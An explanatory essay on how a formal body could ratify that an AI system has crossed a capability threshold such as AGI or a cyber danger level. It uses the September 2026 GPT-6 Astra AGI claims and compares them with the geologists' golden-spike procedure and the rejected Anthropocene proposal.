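# How expert bodies should formally decide that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

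## What it means to declare that an AI system has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which some rule, duty or label takes effect. Laws, company safety policies and contracts increasingly depend on such thresholds. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. Others are defined by a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. There is no agreed way to establish that a system has reached a threshold. This problem became hard to ignore in September 2026, when two of the industry's most prominent executives announced within days of each other that AGI had arrived, without citing a test.

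### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told journalists AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted.

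When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reprints his answer from The New Stack, a technology site. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he thought the model that crossed the threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

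Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the data centre, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang was not a neutral observer, because Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out. He had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", a claim that recent research papers contradicted, as Kahn (2026) reported at the time in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Neither statement had any official standing, so nobody made him withdraw the first before he issued the second.

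The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition in mind. According to The Next Web, he was using one of OpenAI's own definitions of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. The AGI Society, a scholarly association, found no particular definition in either man's statement. The interview supports the AGI Society's reading. In it, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing", remarked that people have their own definitions, and said the real question was whether a system operates "the way you would expect for a real AI", which depends on what the listener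 expects.

OpenAI's charter, a published statement of its aims, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* quotes this definition alongside Brockman's remark. OpenAI also has a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called GDPval, built to measure economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left GDPval out. The omission does not show that Astra would have done badly, but it does show that the announcement was far removed from the one definition to which anyone might have held the company.

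### What the AGI Society found

On 10 September the society published a comparison of its own, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's known results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must hold a conversation that passes for a person's. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Nils Nilsson's employment test covers the jobs that people do for pay, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten hard and very different tasks, and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

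Testers had tried Astra on reasoning, software, computer use, science and professional work, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other dimensions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied instead on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also had trouble deciding exactly what the claim was about, as any future panel will. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The society observed that an achievement shared by two systems is not necessarily an achievement of the one the executives were praising.

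It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." That leaves no agreed way to frame the question of whether Astra has achieved AGI, which counts against confident denials as well as confident claims. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation and governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it against. Her reason better supports the view that nobody can say whether Astra has achieved AGI than the view that it has not.

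When there are many tests to choose from, a company can also cite the ones its model passes, while a critic cites the ones it fails. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing the latter, because he had helped write one published definition of AGI but then argued against Huang using the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge may be unfair, since Marcus had put the ten tasks on record beforehand. But without a definition that both sides accepted in advance, no one can settle whether he unfairly changed the standard.

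### Declaration, marker, finding and consequence

A *declaration* is an official statement, by a body entitled to make it, that a threshold has been crossed. By that standard, no one declared in September that AGI had been reached. Brockman's position might have allowed him to do so for OpenAI, but he declined when a reporter invited him to. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the word AGI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Huang spoke for a supplier, which had no authority to make a declaration. The Next Web notes that no regulator certifies AGI.

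A *marker* is the single observable sign that people choose to set a boundary. It could be eight out of ten on the Marcus and Brundage list or a given score on a named benchmark. A marker is only a proxy for the thing of interest. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Astra did very well on it, but the foundation said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test". If Walsh is right, a committee would have to choose a marker for AGI and defend the choice, because there is no single correct one to discover.

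The remaining distinction is between a *finding*, the factual judgement that a system has crossed the threshold, and a *consequence*, what somebody must then do. A statement can easily include one without the other. Brockman offered something close to a finding, with no consequence attached. On the same day that Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that did nearly the reverse, making a case for action that did not depend on whether Astra was AGI. The Next Web reports that he urged extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

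### Milestones and danger levels

AGI is a milestone in AI progress that people care about for many reasons, some commercial and some close to philosophical. A danger level is narrower and describes a specific harm that a system could cause or help cause, so that someone will take precautions. The harms that come up most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up the others.

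Astra is also an example of a danger level. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety precautions to the risks a model presents. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across well-protected systems without a person directing each step. As a result, OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to certain partners, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, Forlini reports.

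In one week, OpenAI spoke about two different thresholds for the same model. It had written down in advance what the cyber threshold meant and how it would respond. It also had a definition of AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, did not apply it, and OpenAI had no duty to act if AGI had been reached. The cyber case is a much better model for a declaration, though it shares one weakness with the AGI claim, which is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response. Outside checks were limited. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review of Astra before release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check. When reporters pressed Brockman on what the American process involved, he declined to elaborate.

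Timing matters less for milestones than for danger levels. If historians decide in 2030 that AGI arrived with some other model, little is lost unless a contract or law depends on the date. A danger level is meant to warn people, so it fails if they recognise it only afterwards. OpenAI seems to have understood this. Axios reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it determined that the model *could* reach the critical level, so some of the consequences took effect before any finding that it had.

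Caution can also do harm. Brockman argued in the Stratechery interview that the instinct to restrict access to cyber-capable models had left defenders less time to fix their systems. He has an interest in wide release, but the point holds in general. A false alarm about a danger level keeps a useful tool from people who need it, and a missed crossing lets the harm occur, whereas an error about a milestone mostly misleads people.

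### Why a threshold needs a decision

A speed limit turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no. It works without a panel of experts because drivers, police and courts agree on how to measure speed and accept the same limit. AI ability is also continuous, and it rises at different rates for different skills, but people disagree about how to measure it.

Whether an AI system has crossed a threshold can depend on how it is tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The difference lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved, while the other also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. If a law had placed a duty on every model scoring above 80%, the duty would have applied to Astra under one set-up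 but not the other. More testing would not have settled the matter, because both scores are correct, so someone would have had to rule on which set-up counts.

Five figures in OpenAI's launch post also changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the post. One of the figures, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods as fact), went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

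A rule requires a yes-or-no decision despite this kind of uncertainty, because a company either releases a model or holds it back, and a legal duty either applies or doesn't. Lawmakers can make the change less abrupt by setting several levels with increasing duties, which is often sensible, but someone still has to decide whether a system has reached each level. To turn a spread of scores into a yes or no, a person or body has to choose what to measure, under which conditions, and how much is enough. If nobody has the authority to make those choices, whoever speaks first and loudest makes them by default, which is roughly what happened in the first week of September 2026.

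### A comparison from geology, and four views

Geologists also set sharp boundaries in a continuous record, using a written procedure that involves markers, votes and ratification. The hardest test of that procedure was the proposed Anthropocene epoch, which they rejected in 2024. But geological boundaries lie in the past, and nobody has to act on them within weeks.

People disagree about how much of that procedure could carry over to AI, and their views fall into four broad groups. Some would copy it, with experts agreeing on a marker in advance and then voting on whether a system has reached it. Others would leave the decision to the executives who must act, and want them to use their judgement to declare early, before the evidence is complete. People who don't trust companies to judge their own systems would leave the decision to a public authority. A fourth group would not declare any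 single threshold, because abilities grow so unevenly that any one boundary is misleading.

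## How geologists ratify a boundary, and the case for copying them

Geologists named most of the units of Earth's history long before they agreed where one ended and the next began. They often named a unit after rocks in one part of Europe and its neighbour after rocks somewhere else. *The "Anthropocene" epoch* (Finney and Edwards, 2016) describes how closer study of those rocks later showed that some neighbouring units overlapped, others had a gap between them, and different regions had competing sets of names. Stanley Finney was then chair of the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), whose job is to replace these with a single worldwide set of units. AGI is at a similar stage, since people have used the term for years without agreeing where it starts.

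The commission's solution is the Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point, or GSSP, an agreed point in one section of rock, ice or sediment that defines the start of a unit of geological time. A unit ends where the next one starts, which rules out gaps and overlaps. Geologists call the point a "golden spike", and where possible they drive a real spike, usually bronze, into the rock. They ratified the first GSSP in 1972, for the boundary between the Silurian and Devonian periods.

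To choose the point, geologists look for a marker, such as the first appearance of a fossil species, and place the point at or close to it. *The Standard Auxiliary Boundary Stratotype* (Head, Aubry and colleagues, 2023) explains that after ratification the point alone fixes the boundary. If someone later finds the same fossil lower down in the same cliff, the boundary stays where it is. Elsewhere, geologists compare local evidence with the reference section to work out which layer formed at the same time as the point. They call this correlation and treat it as ordinary research. A committee may endorse a few supporting sections, but it does not vote on every site.

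### From working group to ratification

ICS has 17 subcommissions, most of which cover one stretch of geological time. When a boundary needs defining, a subcommission sets up a working group of specialists, who study candidate sections around the world and draft a proposal. Four bodies then have to approve it, ending with the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), ICS's parent body.

| Stage | Who votes | Needed to pass |
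|---|---|---|
| Working group | Specialists on the boundary, at most 40 | 60% |
| Subcommission | Its officers and up to 20 other members | 60% |
| ICS | Three executive officers and the 17 subcommission chairs | 60% |
| IUGS | Its Executive Committee | Simple majority |

The working group knows the most about the boundary, but its members may have spent years on one answer. When a proposal reaches ICS, most of the voters specialise in other periods and have less reason to prefer one candidate. Finney and Edwards argue that ratified boundaries get their authority from these repeated reviews and the strict criteria reviewers apply.

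The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Statutes 2017* (2017) requires a proposal to win 60% of the votes delivered, with at least 60% of members taking part. If too few take part, the body holds a second round. The commission's online guide, *Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Points*, sets a stricter rule for subcommissions, requiring approval from more than 60% of all voting members. A member who never replies therefore in effect votes no under the guide's rule but does not affect the percentage under the statutes. Members may also abstain, but the statutes do not specify whether an abstention counts as a delivered vote. A body that ruled on AI systems would need to settle that before its first close vote.

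Geologists arrived at these rules by fixing earlier ones. In 1986 the quorum was only 35% because money for travel was short, according to *Guidelines and Statutes of the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS)* (Cowie, Ziegler and colleagues, 1986). In 1996 ICS was still counting members who did not reply as yes votes. A circular that year from ISSC, the ICS subcommission on stratigraphic classification, reports that ICS officers proposed ending this after a request from IUGS. An ISSC newsletter records that critics later accused ICS of being undemocratic, and that ICS had to change its voting procedures again to satisfy IUGS.

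The statutes also govern members' conduct during a vote. Discussion must end before the ballots go out, and members then have 30 days to reply. During that time, nobody may try to influence other voters by sending them arguments or revealing their own ballot. Anyone who does so loses their vote and receives a reprimand. This prevents a last-minute campaign that the other side has no time to answer.

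Members vote as individuals and do not represent a country, an employer or a school of thought, so they are not bound by instructions and can change their minds. Cowie and colleagues trace this principle to the committee that settled the Silurian–Devonian boundary, which learned that experts can reach agreement only if they have that freedom.

Voting members serve four-year terms and may extend them twice, for a maximum of twelve years. Officers may serve up to eight. A working group has four years to finish its task and can have four more if it is making progress. After that, the subcommission should dissolve it and decide whether to start again.

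Once IUGS has ratified a boundary, nobody may propose changing it for ten years. This rule is in the guide but not in the 2017 statutes. It stops whoever lost the vote from reopening the question, but it cannot make people use the boundary. In 1985 IUGS ratified a point at Vrica in Italy, about 1.8 million years old, as the start of the Pleistocene epoch. Some specialists ignored it and kept using a level about 2.5 million years old. The 1996 ISSC circular criticized IUGS for wanting a special committee to resolve the dispute outside the normal procedure. In 2009 IUGS ratified the older level. A body that declared AGI by a marker most researchers thought was irrelevant could likewise expect researchers to ignore its declaration.

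### What a proposal has to show

The criteria come from guidelines that Jürgen Remane and colleagues revised in 1996, which Head and colleagues describe as still the fundamental authority on defining boundaries. In May 2025, Coe, Erba and Henderson turned these criteria into a template in *Guidelines and proforma for a GSSP/GSSA proposal to the ICS*. A full proposal should run to about 20,000 words, most of them meant to rule out particular mistakes.

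A proposal has to name one *primary marker*, an observable and unambiguous change in the layers, such as a fossil's first appearance, a chemical shift or a reversal of Earth's magnetic field. Without an agreed marker, geologists could follow different signs and draw the line in different places. One exception is the Maastrichtian stage, near the end of the Cretaceous, whose marker is the average position of twelve equally weighted fossil criteria. Coe and colleagues warn that a marker's scientific merits must outweigh "any specialist favouritism or historical preference", presumably because an expert on one group of fossils is likely to prefer that group.

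The marker does not have to be important in itself. The Ordovician, Devonian, Carboniferous and Permian periods each begin at the lowest occurrence of a single species of small, extinct sea animal. Finney and Edwards explain that geologists chose these levels because they could trace them reliably around the world. Many ratified boundaries do not coincide with any great change in the Earth or in life.

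*Secondary markers* are needed because no single marker is found everywhere. A sea creature leaves no fossils in a desert, but a magnetic reversal may be recorded in both places. Secondary markers also help geologists notice when the primary marker is misleading. Proposers who have not used one of the standard methods are asked in the template to explain why, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient result.

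Sediment must also have built up continuously across the boundary, in the same kind of environment. If deposition stopped for 100,000 years and a new species arrived during the pause, its fossils would first appear in the layer where deposition resumed, and geologists would date its arrival too late. A change from deep to shallow water can cause a similar error, because a species may appear there only when conditions suit it, long after it evolved. The section must also be thick enough to study in detail and free of folding or heating that could disturb the layers or overwrite their chemical and magnetic signals.

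According to the International Commission on Stratigraphy, the most important criterion is that geologists can *correlate* the boundary, or trace it from place to place, across as much of the world as possible. Cowie and colleagues insisted that geologists show they can trace a level widely before they vote to make it a boundary, because otherwise they might ratify one that they can identify in only one valley.

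The rock section should preferably contain minerals that can be dated, but the definition of a GSSP does not include its age in years, so geologists can improve the age without moving the boundary. *The ICS international chronostratigraphic chart this decade* (Cohen, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 revised ages in the December 2024 edition of the ICS chart of geological time alone.

Finally, the site needs protection and free access for researchers of every nationality, so that anyone who doubts the evidence can check it. Cohen and colleagues describe a GSSP in southern China, ratified in 2004, that a hydroelectric dam later put permanently under water. Geologists traced the layers to an accessible site nearby, and IUGS ratified the replacement in 2023. Cowie and colleagues asked proposers to record the position of the spike in words, drawings and photographs, in case vandals removed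 it.

### The start of the Holocene

The Holocene, the present warm epoch, began when the last cold phase of the ice age ended. For decades geologists put its start at 10,000 radiocarbon years ago, a round number that a scientific commission had adopted as a temporary convention. In 2008 IUGS replaced it with a GSSP 1,492.45 metres deep in NorthGRIP2, an ice core from central Greenland.

In *Formal definition and dating of the GSSP (Global Stratotype Section and Point)*, Walker, Johnsen and colleagues (2009) use an abrupt shift in deuterium excess as the primary marker. Deuterium excess is calculated from the heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen in the ice, and it reflects conditions where the moisture first evaporated. Other measurements, including oxygen isotopes, dust, several chemicals and the thickness of each year's layer, changed at about the same time but more gradually, and they serve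 as secondary markers. People care about the warming, which took time, and the team chose the measurement that marked its beginning most sharply.

Snow in central Greenland leaves a visible or measurable layer each year, so the team could date the boundary by counting layers. They dated it to 11,700 years before AD 2000, with a maximum counting error of 99 years, or less than 1%. Few boundaries are this precise. Head and colleagues point out that fossils are usually much less exact, because a new species takes time to spread from where it evolved.

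An ice core is an unusual choice, because ICS prefers sea-floor sediments and wants a site that people can visit. The Holocene's reference is an archived core, and five supporting sections help geologists find the same boundary elsewhere. In 2018 ICS and IUGS divided the Holocene into three stages but kept the 2008 point as the start of the earliest one, so nobody who had relied on it had to change anything.

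### The case for the same design in AI

Cowie and colleagues distinguish questions of fact, which people answer by discovery, from questions of convention, which they answer by asking what is useful. Whether a rock contains a certain fossil is a question of fact, but where the Devonian should start is a convention, and a vote is a reasonable way to settle it. Likewise, Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness is a fact, but where AGI should start is a convention. Critics who object that you can't vote on the truth are right about the score, but they offer no better way to set the boundary.

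The best reason to copy geology is that people would have to write down the criteria before they had a system to argue about. Suppose that in 2025 a recognised body had ratified a marker for AGI, such as eight of the ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed, and had also named the examiners, fixed the harness and listed several secondary tests. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, anyone could have asked how many of the tasks Astra had passed. Marcus would have had to accept the same list, whatever the result. People might still have thought the marker was poor, but they could no longer have switched tests after seeing the scores.

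There is already political demand for such lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Its signatories included Nobel laureates and prominent AI researchers. It called for clear, verifiable limits that governments would enforce, but left governments to work out what the limits should be. A red line is a prohibition rather than a capability threshold, but a prohibition on building systems that can do some dangerous thing requires a test of whether a system can do it. Governments would therefore still need rules much like those Remane and colleagues supplied for geology.

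Another advantage of the geological design is that different people would propose and approve a decision. The company would supply evidence to a working group, and people outside both would vote on the result. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself whether Astra had crossed the cyber threshold. Geology doesn't fully separate the two roles. A subcommission's chair votes on a proposal in the subcommission and again at ICS. Head and colleagues also found that the working group on dividing the Holocene had itself approved two supporting sections, in a paper that every member of the group had co-authored. They recommended that subcommissions approve such sections in future, and the current template requires this. An AI body would have to be stricter from the start, because an AI company has far more money at stake than a geologist does.

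A supermajority also makes a declaration harder to dismiss. If a body declared AGI by eleven votes to nine, the losing side would reasonably regard the question as open. But requiring a supermajority lets a minority block a declaration that most of the experts support. That may not matter much for a milestone such as AGI, but for a danger level it could prevent a warning.

Geologists also keep much better records than the AI industry does. A proposal has to include the exact wording of each motion and the number of votes for, against and abstaining. The TimeScale Foundation's *GSSP Rules*, a checklist revised from the 1996 guidelines, adds the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. Coe and colleagues ask for uncertainties, alternative interpretations and an explanation of each method that the proposers did not use. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to explain why its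 launch materials for Astra left out GDPval. ICS also logs every change to its chart and keeps the old versions online. If OpenAI had kept a similar log, readers could have spotted the changed figures in its launch post without archived copies.

The stability requirement needs the most alteration. Ten years without changes suits a boundary that is millions of years old, but an AI benchmark can become useless much sooner because developers train their systems to do well on it. A shorter freeze, perhaps a year or two, would still stop companies and critics from moving the line whenever a new model came out. Geologists also want open access to the evidence, but published test questions can end up in a model's training data. An AI body would probably have to publish its method, keep the questions secret, and let independent examiners repeat the test. This is weaker than open access because outsiders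 would have to trust the examiners.

A deeper difference is that geologists can examine the whole record and check that a marker works in Greenland, Germany and Japan before they vote, whereas an AI panel that ratified a marker in advance would be choosing it before any system had reached it. The panel might later find that a system could reach the marker without having the ability that mattered. Secondary markers would help to reveal this, and the panel would need a way to reopen the threshold early if they did. Even then, a panel that writes criteria in advance has to accept that some of them will turn out to be wrong.

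### Whether the procedure is too slow

Geologists ratify boundaries slowly. Cohen and colleagues count 81 GSSPs for the 102 stages of the past 539 million years, more than half a century after the first one, and only 17 of the 81 date from the last twelve years. In *Overview of Global Boundary Stratotype Sections and Points (GSSP's)*, from June 2004, Ogg expected a GSSP for the Holocene in 2005 and one for the Upper Pleistocene in 2006. The Holocene GSSP wasn't ratified until 2008, and the Upper Pleistocene still doesn't have one. A working group may spend eight years on a single boundary, which is far too slow for deciding whether a company can release a model next month.

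Voting accounts for little of this time. Each ballot lasts 30 days, so a proposal could pass the working group, the subcommission and ICS in about three months, plus however long IUGS needed. ICS then updates its chart within days or weeks. Geologists spend the rest of the time finding sections, collecting evidence and arguing about it. An AI body could do most of the equivalent work before any system came near the threshold, by choosing the marker, testing the harness and deciding what score was enough. When a company produced a strong candidate, examiners would only have to run the tests and report whether it had passed.

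This answer works only if ratifying a threshold and finding that a system has crossed it are separate steps, and geology has a formal procedure only for ratifying. Once the Holocene has a GSSP, a geologist in Japan can correlate a lake bed with it and publish the result, which others can then dispute. Little harm follows if the geologist is wrong. A finding that an AI model has crossed a threshold could stop its release, so the company would probably dispute it, and someone would have to rule quickly. People who want to copy geology therefore have to add a fast, authoritative process for findings and create a body to run it.

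Agreeing on the criteria could also take longer than expected. When ICS officers circulated a draft of what became the 1996 guidelines, eight people answered a questionnaire from the ISSC, and only one wanted to approve it as written. Amos Salvador, who had edited the leading guide to stratigraphy, called it "confusing, verbose" and wanted to start again. Remane and colleagues nevertheless published the revised guidelines that year, and geologists still use them. Experts can evidently agree on rules when they have a reason to finish, but AI researchers have much less in common than these geologists, who already shared a discipline, methods and a commission with decades of practice.

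Geologists also had the advantage that few people outside their field cared about the result. No industry stood to gain if the Holocene began a century earlier, and nobody campaigned for a particular start date. But the term "Anthropocene" was already famous when its supporters put it through the same procedure. The subcommission had to decide on it in public, and rejected it in early 2024.

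## How the Anthropocene proposal was built and voted down

The idea of the Anthropocene came from outside geology. In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer suggested the word for the present time, in which people profoundly alter many of Earth's natural conditions. Rull (2024) points out in *The ‘Anthropocene’* that the name implied a rank, because geologists reserve the ending "-cene" for epochs such as the Pleistocene and the Holocene. The name didn't specify when the epoch began, and Crutzen and Stoermer thought it might cover the last few centuries, a few thousand years or even the whole Holocene.

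### The working group and its date

In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy (SQS), the ICS body that covers the last 2.6 million years, set up the Anthropocene Working Group (AWG) to examine the idea. Philip Gibbard, then chair of the SQS, initiated this but later became one of the proposal's leading opponents. According to *The Anthropocene* (2024), the IUGS's account of the affair, the AWG began as a small group of geoscientists and grew to more than 30 members, some from archaeology, the humanities and law.

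*Anthropocene dust up what it means* (2024) reports that at a congress in Cape Town in 2016, a majority of the AWG decided that the Anthropocene "possesses geological reality". The group put the Anthropocene's start in the mid-20th century, when population, industry and global trade began to rise steeply, a change researchers call the Great Acceleration. It confirmed these decisions in a binding vote in 2019. According to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the ‘Anthropocene’*, 33 of the 34 members voted, with 29 (88%) in favour of a formal unit defined by a GSSP and four against. Members also voted 29 to 4 to use a mid-20th-century signal as the main guide to the unit's start.

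By then ICS was losing patience. In 2018 its chair, David Harper, and Gibbard, by then its secretary general, asked the AWG to stop all other work and write a proposal that the SQS could vote on. The AWG replied that it needed more time to settle on a site, and ICS reluctantly agreed. Within the AWG, only the geoscientists would vote on the proposal. The SQS's page marks 22 of the AWG's 33 listed members as voters, and those without a vote include the historians Naomi Oreskes and John McNeill.

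Lack of money was part of the reason for the delay. *Anthropocene angst* (Damianos 2024), a study based on four years of observing the AWG, reports that no natural science funder supported the group. The AWG could not do its own field research until 2018, when it secured funding from the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a cultural institution in Berlin. It therefore chose its date two years before it could pay to examine any candidate site.

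Rull reports that critics thought this was the wrong way round, because the international guide to stratigraphy tells geologists to find distinctive rocks first and date their base afterwards. The AWG's leaders disagree. In *Response to Damianos*, Waters, Zalasiewicz and colleagues (2025) argue that geologists usually notice a large change in the planet first and then look for a marker that captures it. The Holocene supports their argument, because geologists had an approximate date for its start decades before they chose an ice core to define it.

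### Twelve sites and a lake

The AWG studied twelve sites with layers distinct enough to tell single years or seasons apart. They included lakes, coral reefs, a peat bog, a cave, Antarctic ice and rubble under Vienna. Rull's table of the results lists a change at every site, at dates from the mid-1940s to about 1960, with deposits above it ranging from 4 millimetres thick in the Italian cave to almost 35 metres in the Antarctic ice.

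The group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, Canada, where a separate layer of sediment settles each year. The primary marker was a sharp rise in plutonium, which is extremely rare in nature but which nuclear tests had scattered around the world. The proposed boundary lay about 15 centimetres down, in the layer from 1952, when thermonuclear tests began. The AWG also found the marker at three supporting sites, in Japan, China and Poland, and listed over 100 other signals, including microplastics, fly ash and pesticide residues. By the standards of the last section, this was an excellent marker, because few geological boundaries can be traced worldwide to a single year.

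The way the group announced its choice did more harm. It held a press conference in July 2023, during an ICS congress in Lille, in a nearby hotel with camera crews and a live stream to Berlin. The SQS had not yet seen a proposal. According to Damianos, the congress organiser showed a slide at the closing ceremony of a red MAGA hat, apparently for "Make the Anthropocene great again", beside a French proverb about putting the cart before the horse. Waters and colleagues answer that the AWG had a contract with its funders to announce the site, that the organisers had withdrawn permission to do so at the venue, and that speakers made clear nothing was final. They also point out that geologists normally publish candidate sites before a vote so that others can comment.

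On 31 October 2023 the AWG sent the SQS a 191-page proposal. It asked for time to add more results from the 15 centimetres of mud. The SQS's voters replied that they did not need the extra results because the evidence was already clear.

### Whether seventy years can be an epoch

Most of the doubters accepted the data. Shortly before the submission, SQS members told Damianos that they had no particular objection to the plutonium measurements. They objected to ending the Holocene for an interval shorter than the dating error on older units. Even the maximum error on the start of the Holocene, 99 years, is longer than the entire proposed epoch. Stanley Finney, by then secretary general of IUGS, called the Anthropocene "a blip of a blip of a blip".

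The AWG replied that an epoch should be judged by the size of the change, not by the time since it began. In a press statement reprinted in *'Grave violation'* (Angus, 2024), the group argued that Earth had left the stable conditions of the Holocene and could not return to them. Waters and colleagues add that models of future climate and changes in living things show that the effects will last for a geologically long time.

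That answer depends partly on a forecast, and critics objected to this. Renato de Almeida, a sedimentary geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos, an earth science magazine, that nobody can know what planetary changes will follow a newly defined epoch. He also thought the Holocene had clearly not ended, because its animals and plants are still here. Gibbard told the magazine that geologists deal only with the past. The AWG's reply is partly fair, since the layers it described already exist. But geologists can't yet compare the Anthropocene with earlier epochs, because they can see the whole of those and only the first 70 years of this one.

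Another objection was that people began to change the planet at different times in different places. Farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the industrial revolution all came before 1952, and none of them started everywhere at once. Jim Clifford, a historian of industrialisation, would rather trace its spread through thousands of sites, beginning with the British coalfields, than look for one spike. Gibbard and others proposed calling the Anthropocene a geological event, which needs no single starting date.

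The AWG placed earlier farms and mines in the Holocene, which geologists already recognise partly by its abundant archaeology, and never claimed that human influence began in 1952. Zalasiewicz, Waters and colleagues (2019), in *A formal Anthropocene is compatible with but distinct from its diachronous anthropogenic counterparts*, contrast the slow and uneven growth of those early effects with the very rapid change that came later. The AWG has the better argument here, because a geological boundary must have the same age everywhere, even when the process behind it began at different times in different places. The Holocene also begins at a sharp signal within a slower warming. But the AWG could not show that 1952 mattered more than other possible dates, because that depends on which human effects one cares about.

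Critics also doubted the layers themselves. The geologist Lucy Edwards, Finney's co-author in 2016, warned that a few centimetres of soft mud could easily be mixed or washed away, or that the lake could dry out. The supporting sections would have reduced this practical problem with the site. Gibbard complained to Eos that the proposal relied on a single set of radioactive markers, while other epochs have many kinds of evidence. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the AWG's list of about 100 markers. Waters and colleagues note that the Holocene's ice core had six markers.

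The proposal met most of the written requirements for a boundary, but failed because most voters did not think there should be an epoch there at all. ICS's statutes set no minimum length for an epoch. Waters and colleagues conclude that the voters applied a preconceived minimum, and call this ideology. A more charitable reading is that the voters used their judgement on a question the rules had left open. In both readings, the AWG had spent years refining its case for the boundary when the voters' main objection was to the epoch itself. An AI panel could repeat the mistake if it agreed on detailed tests for AGI while several members privately believed that no system without a body could qualify. To avoid this, the panel would need to vote on whether AGI requires a body before anyone started testing.

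### The charge of politics

Finney and Edwards asked in the subtitle of their 2016 paper whether the Anthropocene was a scientific decision or a political statement. Finney later said that the AWG's leaders were having too much fun getting publicity. In *COMMENT*, a reply to the paper, Zalasiewicz, Waters and Wolfe agreed that geologists should keep the evidence separate from its policy implications. They described the Anthropocene as a hypothesis from earth system science that they were testing in geological layers.

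Damianos sides largely with the critics. He points out that Crutzen's 2002 article gave scientists and engineers the "daunting task" of guiding society towards sustainable management, possibly with large-scale geo-engineering. He argues that the AWG adopted this purpose and presented a warning about the future as a geological fact. His best evidence is that Colin Waters, the group's chair, told New Scientist in December 2023 that rejecting the epoch would be "almost akin to someone saying climate change doesn't exist".

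Waters and colleagues object that Damianos left out the sentence before the remark, in which Waters worried about how a rejection might look. It does soften the remark. But less than six weeks before voting opened, Waters, the chair of the working group, was still telling the public that a "no" would resemble climate denial, and that resemblance has nothing to do with whether the layers justify an epoch.

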